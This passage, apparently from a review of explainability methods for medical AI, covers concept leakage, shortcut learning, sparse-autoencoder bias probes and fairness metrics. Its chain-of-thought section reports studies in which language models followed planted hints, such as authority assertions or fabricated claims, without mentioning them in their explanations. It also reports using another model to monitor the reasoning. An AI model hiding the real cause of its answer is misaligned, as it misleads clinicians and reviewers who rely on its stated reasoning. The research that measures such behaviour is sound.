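Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's version of it, and Y is the diagnosis. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. So there is leakage if the network's version of the concept gives more information about the diagnosis than the true concept does.

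Leakage can be so severe that a long list of concepts gives good accuracy even if the scores have no connection to the concepts' names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear rule can separate the image classes using a representation of d numbers, a bottleneck of random concepts will very probably preserve that separation once the number of concepts is on the order of d.

One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to everyday image datasets. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an existing model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its task head uses class information contained in continuous concept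 scores.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the task in four designs. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, the worst design scored 0.108 and the best, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, which means the concepts don't explain the prediction.

Leakage also affects what happens when a doctor corrects a concept. If the doctor marks the heart as normal, the software typically replaces the network's internal score with a low value, the 5th percentile of past scores. This also erases any other information in the score, such as the sign that the patient was too ill to leave bed. The predicted risk then changes partly because that information was lost, which the doctor doesn't know.

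Rounding each concept score to yes or no before the last step removes the information in the decimals, although a network can still pass on some extra information through the concepts it gets wrong. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training penalty for anything in a score that the concept alone wouldn't predict. Both approaches can reduce accuracy, since a short list of concepts rarely contains everything relevant to a diagnosis. Reporting accuracy with and without the restriction would at least show how much the model depends on information outside its named concepts.

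### Plausible, correct and faithful reasons

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before or with its answer. Suppose a referral letter mentions that a consultant suspects a blood clot in the lung. The model agrees, and writes that the patient had surgery last week, has a fast pulse and is low on oxygen.

These reasons would convince most readers, so they are plausible. They are also correct if the facts are in the record and support the diagnosis. But they are unfaithful if the model would have agreed with any diagnosis the consultant named. A chain of thought that cited only the consultant's opinion would have been faithful but medically weak.

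Reader ratings measure plausibility, and they depend on who the reader is. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, showed five physicians and ten laypeople three commercial models' answers to 30 health questions posted online. The laypeople rated the three models about equally, while the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness.

Researchers measure correctness by comparing a model's reasoning with an expert's. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe one such benchmark, MedR-Bench, which takes its reference reasoning from 1,453 published cases. They note that a match with the reference doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the stated steps caused the answer. Faithfulness had the weakest coverage of the six aspects of clinical reasoning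 they reviewed, and they found only one clinical study that removed stated reasons and checked whether the answer changed.

### Removing the stated reasons

In one of at least two such studies, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical exam questions. The models had to quote the question in each reasoning step. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

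They also report that removals "rescued" wrong answers at a higher rate than they damaged right ones, and they take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is weak because ChatGPT's rescue rate depends on only the 8 questions it got wrong. Its average accuracy fell by two percentage points after the removals, so overall the removals damaged slightly more answers than they rescued.

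*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the main clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one, which changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones, which the paper calls a correctness paradox.

Much of this has a less worrying explanation. A doctor might diagnose a heart attack from chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and a high troponin level. Any two of these might be enough, so removing one wouldn't change the diagnosis, even though the doctor used all three. Easy questions tend to contain surplus evidence like this, and models usually get them right. Wrong answers are often close calls that any edit could change. The models also gave varying answers to identical questions, and the least consistent one repeated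 its answer only 73% of the time, so some of the changes may have been due to chance.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard the test is to run. The question describes a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini concluded that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and listed the syndrome among its reasons. The researchers count the syndrome as a real cause of the answer because removing it changed the answer. But the paper's summary of the case doesn't mention the syndrome, so it's unclear what they removed.

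These studies are decent evidence that many stated reasons aren't individually necessary, but they don't establish that the models ignored those reasons. A fairer test would also remove several reasons together and compare the result with that of removing the same amount of uncited text.

### Adding a hint

In another test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

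In an early version, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then chose that position more often on new questions, and their explanations omitted the pattern. When Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on the three newer models, the position of the answers made almost no difference.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested how often models that write a long chain of thought before answering disclose a hint they were given. Its six kinds of hint, which *Lie to Me* (2026) reuses, include a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model chose the answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer key in the question's metadata. Disclosure rates were often below 20%, according to Linzmayer and Elhadad's *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context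 in Medical Question Answering* (2026).

Later work separates the chain of thought from the final response, because users often see only the response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models with public weights. The chain of thought mentioned the hint but the response did not in 55.4% of these cases, and neither mentioned it in 11.8%.

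Afolabi and colleagues gave the models medical questions and told them that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. Following an explicit hint isn't surprising in models trained to follow instructions, but a doctor who read only the explanation often wouldn't know that the model had done so.

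Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a much larger test, with 8,627 medical questions and three models. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, shows users only its response, while the other two also show their chains of thought. The researchers added either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They checked whether the text mentioned the addition on 1,153 of the questions.

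| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a fabricated claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response mentioned the claim | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Response mentioned the assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |

So the bare assertion had more influence, and responses mentioned it less often. The last two rows include cases in which the model resisted, so they don't directly measure how often a misled model failed to mention the assertion. But 87% of GPT-5.4's responses didn't mention it, and 61% of those chose the wrong option. That means about 53% of all its responses were wrong and didn't mention the assertion, though a few of these would have been wrong anyway.

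The assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, but by only 4 points when it came from the patient. Real records could mislead a model in a similar way, because staff sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from note to note until it looks like established history.

The chains of thought were more informative than the responses. In the two models that show them, the chains of thought mentioned the added text 81% to 98% of the time. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to detect misled answers. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, with a 5% false alarm rate. It never caught more than 32% from the responses. They wrote the guidance after studying the same data, so the 78% is probably optimistic. Still, a hospital that can choose between two similar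 models has a reason to prefer one whose chain of thought it can read.

A hint can also shape the reasoning without being mentioned in it. The researchers took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each one off at various points, added the first part to the original question without the hint, and had the model finish 30 times. When the hint had been a fabricated claim, the first 35% of the text was typically enough for the model to reach the wrong answer at least half the time, compared with 72% when it had been a bare assertion. A reader might find each sentence reasonable even though together they led the model to the wrong answer.

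*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", since any short account of a large computation leaves things out, and the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer. But a safety reviewer most needs to know which factor decided the answer, and a chain of thought that can omit that factor is a poor basis for ruling anything out.

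Passing a hint test is weak evidence too. It shows that a model tends to mention the kind of influence researchers planted, but they can't plant every influence a real record contains. For example, a patient's race may affect an answer even when the note never states it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such influences in its internal activity. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as a patient's race, from that activity. Image models, for instance, can pick up race from X-rays. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it.

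A sparse autoencoder tries to split the internal numbers into parts that people can interpret. At a given layer, the model has a list of numbers h for each piece of text. The autoencoder rewrites h as a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then rebuilds it:

h ≈ Wz + b

Each entry in z is a candidate concept, or feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the text that activates it most strongly and often have another language model write a label.

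In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied this method to two small Gemma-2 models from Google. The public labels often didn't suit medical text. One feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

They then trained a probe to predict from these features whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature alone reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

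To see whether the feature affects the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace turned it up:

z′ = z + α × z_max

The researchers changed only the entry for this feature, then asked the models whether each of 500 hospital patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning the feature up raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

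None of the written reasons mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. A reviewer who relied on that explanation would have missed the cause.

The experiment shows that this feature can change the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of race. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so turning it up may have added an association with violence directly. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasons, so the reasons couldn't have influenced the answer. These were small models, and models that reason at length before answering might mention more.

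Turning the feature off reduced bias in a simple task. When asked to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and turning the feature off lowered it to 46%.

The results were much weaker on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace took notes about real patients, added "African-American" or "white", and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of a given condition. For uterine fibroids, the log odds of "yes" were 0.51 higher for the "African-American" version, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. Removing seven to nine race features reduced this difference by only about 0.05. Across five tasks, removing the features helped marginally in two and had no effect in three. Simply telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four tasks but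 overcorrected in the fifth.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be spread across many features in these tasks and mixed with medical information. If so, a reviewer can't conclude that a model ignores race just because its race features are off. The simplest test in the study, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to change the stated race and compare the answers. The difference was statistically significant on every task.

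### Auditing a discharge model

Cho and colleagues used explanations to change what a model learns. The model had to predict from clinical notes which patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 operations at one American hospital, and 438 of the patients went home the next day. Even notes from the day of surgery can contain phrases such as "likely home tomorrow", so the model could predict correctly by repeating what the staff had already planned.

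The researchers trained BioClinicalBERT on the notes and calculated SHAP values for each word or word fragment. Terms such as "discharge" and "dc" had some of the highest values. They then masked every term that had a high SHAP value and was on their list of discharge-related words, and trained the same kind of model again. They left the test notes unmasked.

| | Original model | After masking |
|---|---|---|
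| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision (share of predicted discharges that happened) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the original model correctly flagged 68 and wrongly flagged about 43 others. The new model correctly flagged 57 and wrongly flagged about 29. Its SHAP values for the discharge terms were also much lower. Cho and colleagues describe the new model as more conservative, better calibrated and less dependent on the shortcut.

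The evidence for the last of these is limited. The researchers didn't mask an equal number of random words for comparison, so some of the change may come from masking any words at all. They also acknowledge that the model may infer a masked word from the words around it. A more direct test would be to delete the discharge phrases from the test notes and count how many predictions change under each model.

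The method can also find only shortcuts that somebody has already thought of, because the researchers masked only terms on a list. The study may contain a shortcut that was not on the list. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they describe excluding only notes from the day before discharge onward, although the paper elsewhere describes using only notes from the day of surgery. A patient who stayed five days could therefore have notes from several days after the operation. If those later notes were included, a phrase like "third day after surgery" would reveal that the patient had not gone home the next day, and it contains none of the discharge words the paper gives as examples.

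Models that used no notes did better than the language model. LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, reached an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042 with coded data such as procedures and demographics. Even logistic regression reached 0.91 and 0.061. A hospital with these data would have little reason to use the language model for this task, however well someone had audited its explanations.

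## Using explanations to find shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid medical link to the condition. Chest drains are a standard example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that lets out trapped air and is visible on an X-ray. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, point out that popular X-ray collections often include images taken after this treatment. A model can therefore find many collapsed lungs by detecting drains, but those patients have already been diagnosed.

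Suppose a hospital tests such a model on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. Eighty of those 100 patients have a drain, as do 20 of the other 900. A model that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 80%, a false alarm rate of about 2% and an AUROC of 0.89, but it would miss all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

Testing doesn't expose the model's reliance on drains because the test images contain the same mix of drains and collapsed lungs as the training images. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) argues more generally that performance figures can easily fail to reveal a shortcut when the training and test data come from the same distribution. An explanation might reveal it, for instance if a heatmap traced the outline of the drain.

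### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, researchers built thousands of AI systems to find COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many of the X-ray models were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources would separate the two classes perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt models of this kind to find out what they relied on.

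DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The first dataset had 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The second, meant to be fairer, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the same region of Spain. The networks reached an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on. When they were tested on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, a loss of roughly half their advantage over guessing.

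Simpler models had the same problem. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

The drop in accuracy showed that something was wrong, and the researchers used saliency maps to look for the cause. Their method, Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

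They also trained a generative adversarial network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease, but it also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited the suspected cues by hand. These are the results for their example images, with the log odds converted to probabilities:

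| Edit | COVID-19 probability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives a positive image's side marker | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Positive image receives a negative image's side marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker were also swapped. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. The markers clearly affected the output, but the positive image stayed positive without its original marker, so the network must have used other cues too. A few edited images also can't show how often a marker determines the classification.

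DeGrave and colleagues chose Expected Gradients partly because they believed such methods provably find the important pixels. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues undermines that belief, but the conclusion about the markers doesn't depend on it, because the swaps tested the markers directly.

### The priest's visit

Deasy, Liò and Ercole (2020) built the intensive care model that associated a priest's visit with death, and described it in *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series*. They gave a neural network the charts, laboratory results and fluid outputs from each patient's first 48 hours, without choosing or cleaning the inputs. After they divided the numerical measurements into ranges, the network had 31,913 possible inputs. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 and 0.72 for two standard severity scores.

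The network learned a weight for each input, so the researchers could rank the inputs by importance. They found that a priest's visit, instructions about resuscitation and the assignment of consent to a next of kin were highly indicative of death.

These are borderline shortcuts, because they do help forecast death. But a doctor learns little from a forecast that repeats what the staff or the family already believe. The forecast could also do harm if it led staff to treat a patient less actively, as the asthma pattern could have done in the pneumonia models.

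Deasy and colleagues suggest that clinicians could disregard such entries and consider the next most important ones. But the score would still reflect the priest's visit, and a clinician can't mentally subtract that effect from a neural network's output. Retraining the model without the three inputs would be better, because it would show how much of the 0.85 remains.

The ranking was useful here because hospital records have named entries, and anyone who reads "priest" can see the problem. Other entries were harder to interpret. For one patient, "no known drug allergies" ranked high, and the researchers couldn't tell why.

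### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Side markers and priests are easy to recognize once an explanation points to them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for.

Researchers planted shortcuts in three collections of images: knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays labeled by bone age. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children before puberty.

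To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the target class. They treated a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the images moved, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class. They therefore knew which models relied on a shortcut and which were sound.

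They tested four heatmap methods and scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. These are the average scores for tagged hand X-rays:

| Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

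The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model didn't. For the dog photographs, plain gradients scored higher with the sound model (0.76) than with the faulty one (0.71). A reviewer who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs to test whether the model relies on it.

A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it, and no map of an untagged image can highlight a tag. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the faulty and sound models (scores of 0.35 to 0.39). Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the unknown shortcut. The scores alone don't prove this, since weak similarity means the maps did differ, but a hospital usually has no sound model to compare against and so couldn't see the difference. None of the methods reliably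 revealed the blurred background, even on blurred images.

They also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but did not detect the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty and sound models looked alike.

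Finally, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed model for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants who weren't warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. So the explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. This study is no basis for assuming that radiologists would notice a blur, although they might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs.

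*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more encouraging finding, that explanations often contain substantial information about a model's dependence on a shortcut, but in a form that people often can't perceive. If so, a program that compares explanations could find shortcuts that a human reviewer would miss.

### Recognizing race from medical images

Experts can't see some cues even in the original image. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROCs were 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data, 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from other sources, and 0.81 on mammograms from the same institution as the training data.

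The researchers then tried to find the cue the networks used. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65, so differences in these factors don't explain the networks' performance.

The cue also had no clear location. Gichoya and colleagues divided chest X-rays into nine squares and found that removing any one had little effect, and that in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps had highlighted lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher. The networks even performed well on images filtered to remove so much coarse structure that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

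Heart ultrasound gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos, did not perform as well across institutions, and seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups. The X-ray finding may therefore not apply to every kind of image.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognize race. As with probes, finding the information doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) showed this for patient sex in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution*. They trained one network to detect fluid around the lungs from data in which nearly all the women had fluid and nearly all the men didn't, and another from balanced data. A probe could read sex from both networks'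 internal activity almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.91. But when each network was tested on the group for which it did worst, the one trained on unbalanced data was much less accurate, so only that network seems to have relied heavily on sex as a shortcut.

### Cues without a location

A heatmap is useful if the model relies on an arrow in the corner of the image, because the heatmap highlights that corner and the reviewer can see that it contains no lung.

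If one hospital's scanner makes slightly sharper images and that hospital treats most of the severe cases, a network could use the sharpness of the ribs and lungs to predict severe disease. The heatmap would then highlight the ribs and lungs, the same areas a radiologist would hope to see highlighted. Abgrall and colleagues note that a saliency map can indicate the region but not which of its features the model used.

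Some cues may have no location for a heatmap to mark. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information about race lies in the number of pixels of each shade of gray rather than in the physical structure. These counts don't depend on where the pixels are, so they would stay the same if all the pixels in an X-ray were shuffled.

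*SpurBreast* (2025) provides breast MRI data for studying both global and local cues. Its developers examined more than 100 features of the patients, machines and scanning methods, and identified two dominant shortcuts: the strength of the scanner's magnet, which affects the whole image, and the orientation of the image, which they classify as local.

A hot spot can be ambiguous even when the cue has a clear location. A chest drain often lies over the collapsed lung, so a hot spot there could come from the drain or from the disease. The 14 × 14 grid that Saporta and colleagues used for Grad-CAM would often be too coarse to separate the two.

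### What a clean explanation is worth

When an explanation highlights a suspicious cue, a reviewer can edit that cue in the input to test whether the model uses it. If the output changes more than it does after similar but irrelevant edits, the model uses the cue, whether or not the explanation is faithful in general.

Explanations can also reveal shortcuts in models that read text. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examined a model that sorted chest X-ray notes by whether they had an abnormal finding. The method flagged the phrase "chest examination" as a cue for "no finding". When the researchers added the phrase to every note, the model correctly identified 2.1% more of the normal notes and 2.2% fewer of the abnormal ones. This test confirmed the shortcut and showed that its effect was modest, which the explanation alone could not have shown.

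When an explanation shows nothing suspicious, reviewers have no cue to test. Suppose that 40 of 100 models use a shortcut and that heatmaps reveal it in 10 of them, with no false alarms. Of the 90 models with clean heatmaps, 30 still use a shortcut, so a clean heatmap lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 40% to 33%. These numbers are invented, but a clean heatmap can't lower the chance much unless heatmaps reveal most shortcuts, and the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that they don't.

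### Automated searches

Recent methods try to reduce the reliance on a person who inspects one heatmap at a time. Achara and colleagues compare heatmaps across a whole dataset. Besides the model under audit, they train a model that predicts sex and a reference model that predicts the disease from balanced data. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance for each model, and take the median rank of each region over all the test images. They then calculate

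ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex)

Each e is what remains of a model's ranking after a linear regression on the reference model's ranking. A high ρ means that the audited model and the sex model tend to rank the same regions higher than the reference model's ranking predicts. For the networks trained on the unbalanced X-rays, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it moved toward zero as the researchers balanced the training data.

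This method can detect reliance on cues that radiologists can't see. But the auditor has to name the attribute first, have it on record for every patient, and find enough balanced data to train the reference model. A high ρ is only a correlation, so it too needs a follow-up test.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts that needs less advance knowledge. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to a pre-trained X-ray encoder and obtained 12,288 features. They kept the 120 that best separated images with a collapsed lung from the others, then had a language model score how likely each was to be a shortcut. In one version they asked it about tubes and drains, and in the other they asked only whether a feature marked something that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, so nobody had to suspect drains beforehand.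 The search can still miss a shortcut spread over many features, or one the language model mistakes for a sign of disease.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both cues in COVIDx, an early public collection, but in none of three collections that medical professionals assembled. This approach suits diffuse cues because it doesn't need a heatmap. But it shows only that a shortcut is available, and it covers only cues for which someone has built a detector.

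### Explanations, edits and tests at other hospitals

A test at another hospital can reveal a problem that nobody suspected, as it did for the COVID-19 models, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centers. When researchers tested models on scans from a different manufacturer or made with a different protocol, the AUROC fell by 0.05 on average. The models may have used shortcuts, or tumors may look different on another machine.

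A model can also pass a test on data from new hospitals while relying on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, at both new and familiar hospitals. If either was associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, it would have raised the networks' scores in both. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from shortcuts.

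Editing a cue is the clearest test of whether a model relies on it, provided that the edit looks realistic and the auditor repeats it on many images. The test covers only the edited cue. If a developer removes the side markers and the output stays the same, the model may still identify the hospital from the brightness of the borders.

The three methods therefore work best together. A drop in accuracy elsewhere gives a reason to search, explanations can suggest candidates, and edits can confirm them. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the search, because the model may have learned a different shortcut.

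Correcting the data often helps more than changing the model. Janizek told Physics World that better data had a very large effect on the COVID-19 models, while the choice of network had a limited effect. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, so that recognizing the hospital does not help the model.

That wouldn't remove the chest drain shortcut, because drains are associated with collapsed lungs at every hospital that treats them. Tests at other hospitals could miss it for the same reason. The developer would need to measure sensitivity separately for patients without a drain. In the invented example, this would show that the model found none of the 20.

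## Using explanations to judge fairness between patient groups

An auditor can measure a model's sensitivity separately for patients without a chest drain, for men and women, or for different ethnic groups. These comparisons need no explanation of the model, but the auditor has to decide which figures should match, because there are several reasonable choices and a model usually can't satisfy them all.

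### Fairness measures

Let A be a patient's group, with Y = 1 if the patient has the condition and Ŷ = 1 if the model flags the patient. Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means that the model flags the same share of groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds compares patients with the same true condition:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

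For y = 1 this requires equal sensitivity, and for y = 0 it requires equal false-alarm rates among healthy patients.

Calibration by group concerns the score S, read as a probability:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s

In each group, 30% of the patients to whom the model gives a 30% risk should turn out to be ill. Predictive parity, a similar measure for flags, requires the same share of flagged patients to be ill in each group.

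All of these measures except the selection rate depend on the labels. If the labels come from a questionnaire that misses girls, a model that reproduces them can have perfect equalized odds while missing the same girls.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group A are ill, and 100 of 1,000 in group B. A model satisfies equalized odds by flagging 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients in both groups:

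| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 67% | 47% |

The selection rates differ, and a flag is much stronger evidence of illness in group A. No adjustment can fix this while the odds stay equal. If p is the share of a group who are ill, t the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

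selection rate = pt + (1 − p)f

share of flagged patients who are ill = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Two patient groups may have different rates of illness even though the model flags the same share of ill patients in both groups and the same share of healthy patients in both. In that case, the model flags the same share of each group overall only if it flags ill and healthy patients at the same rate, which makes it no better than guessing. The share of flagged patients who are ill is the same in both groups only if the model flags no healthy patients or no ill patients.

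Calibration causes a similar conflict. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals p. Let m₁ be the average score of ill patients and m₀ that of healthy patients, so that

p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ = p

If sensitivity and false-alarm rates are equal at every threshold, both groups have the same m₁ and m₀. The equation then has only one solution for p, unless m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. So two groups with different rates of illness can't have both properties unless the model is perfect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, gives the general result that equal selection rates, equalized odds and calibration can't all hold when the groups' underlying rates differ.

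For example, the scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, were calibrated across races, but its error rates differed by race, according to *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025).

Choosing a fairness measure means deciding which harm to avoid, and an explanation of the model can't settle that decision. For screening, where the main danger is a missed disease, Anderson and Visweswaran recommend equalized odds, especially equal sensitivity. They suggest predictive parity as a secondary measure if a positive result leads to an invasive procedure. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Palama, Kadiri and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises hospitals to settle conflicts between measures by minimizing clinical harm.

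### Importance as a sign of bias

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist for people who develop or evaluate explanations of clinical AI. Its fairness item suggests that a model could be biased if inputs such as age, race, gender or length of stay have disproportionately high importance. It also recommends combining explanations with fairness measures such as equalized odds.

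That second piece of advice is essential because importance alone can mislead in both directions. Suppose a model ignores race and flags every patient with three or more past visits to the hospital. Of the ill patients, 80% in group A and 50% in group B have that many visits, perhaps because group B lives further away or finds it harder to take time off work. The usual version of SHAP correctly gives race an attribution of exactly zero, yet the model's sensitivity is 30 percentage points lower in group B than in group A.

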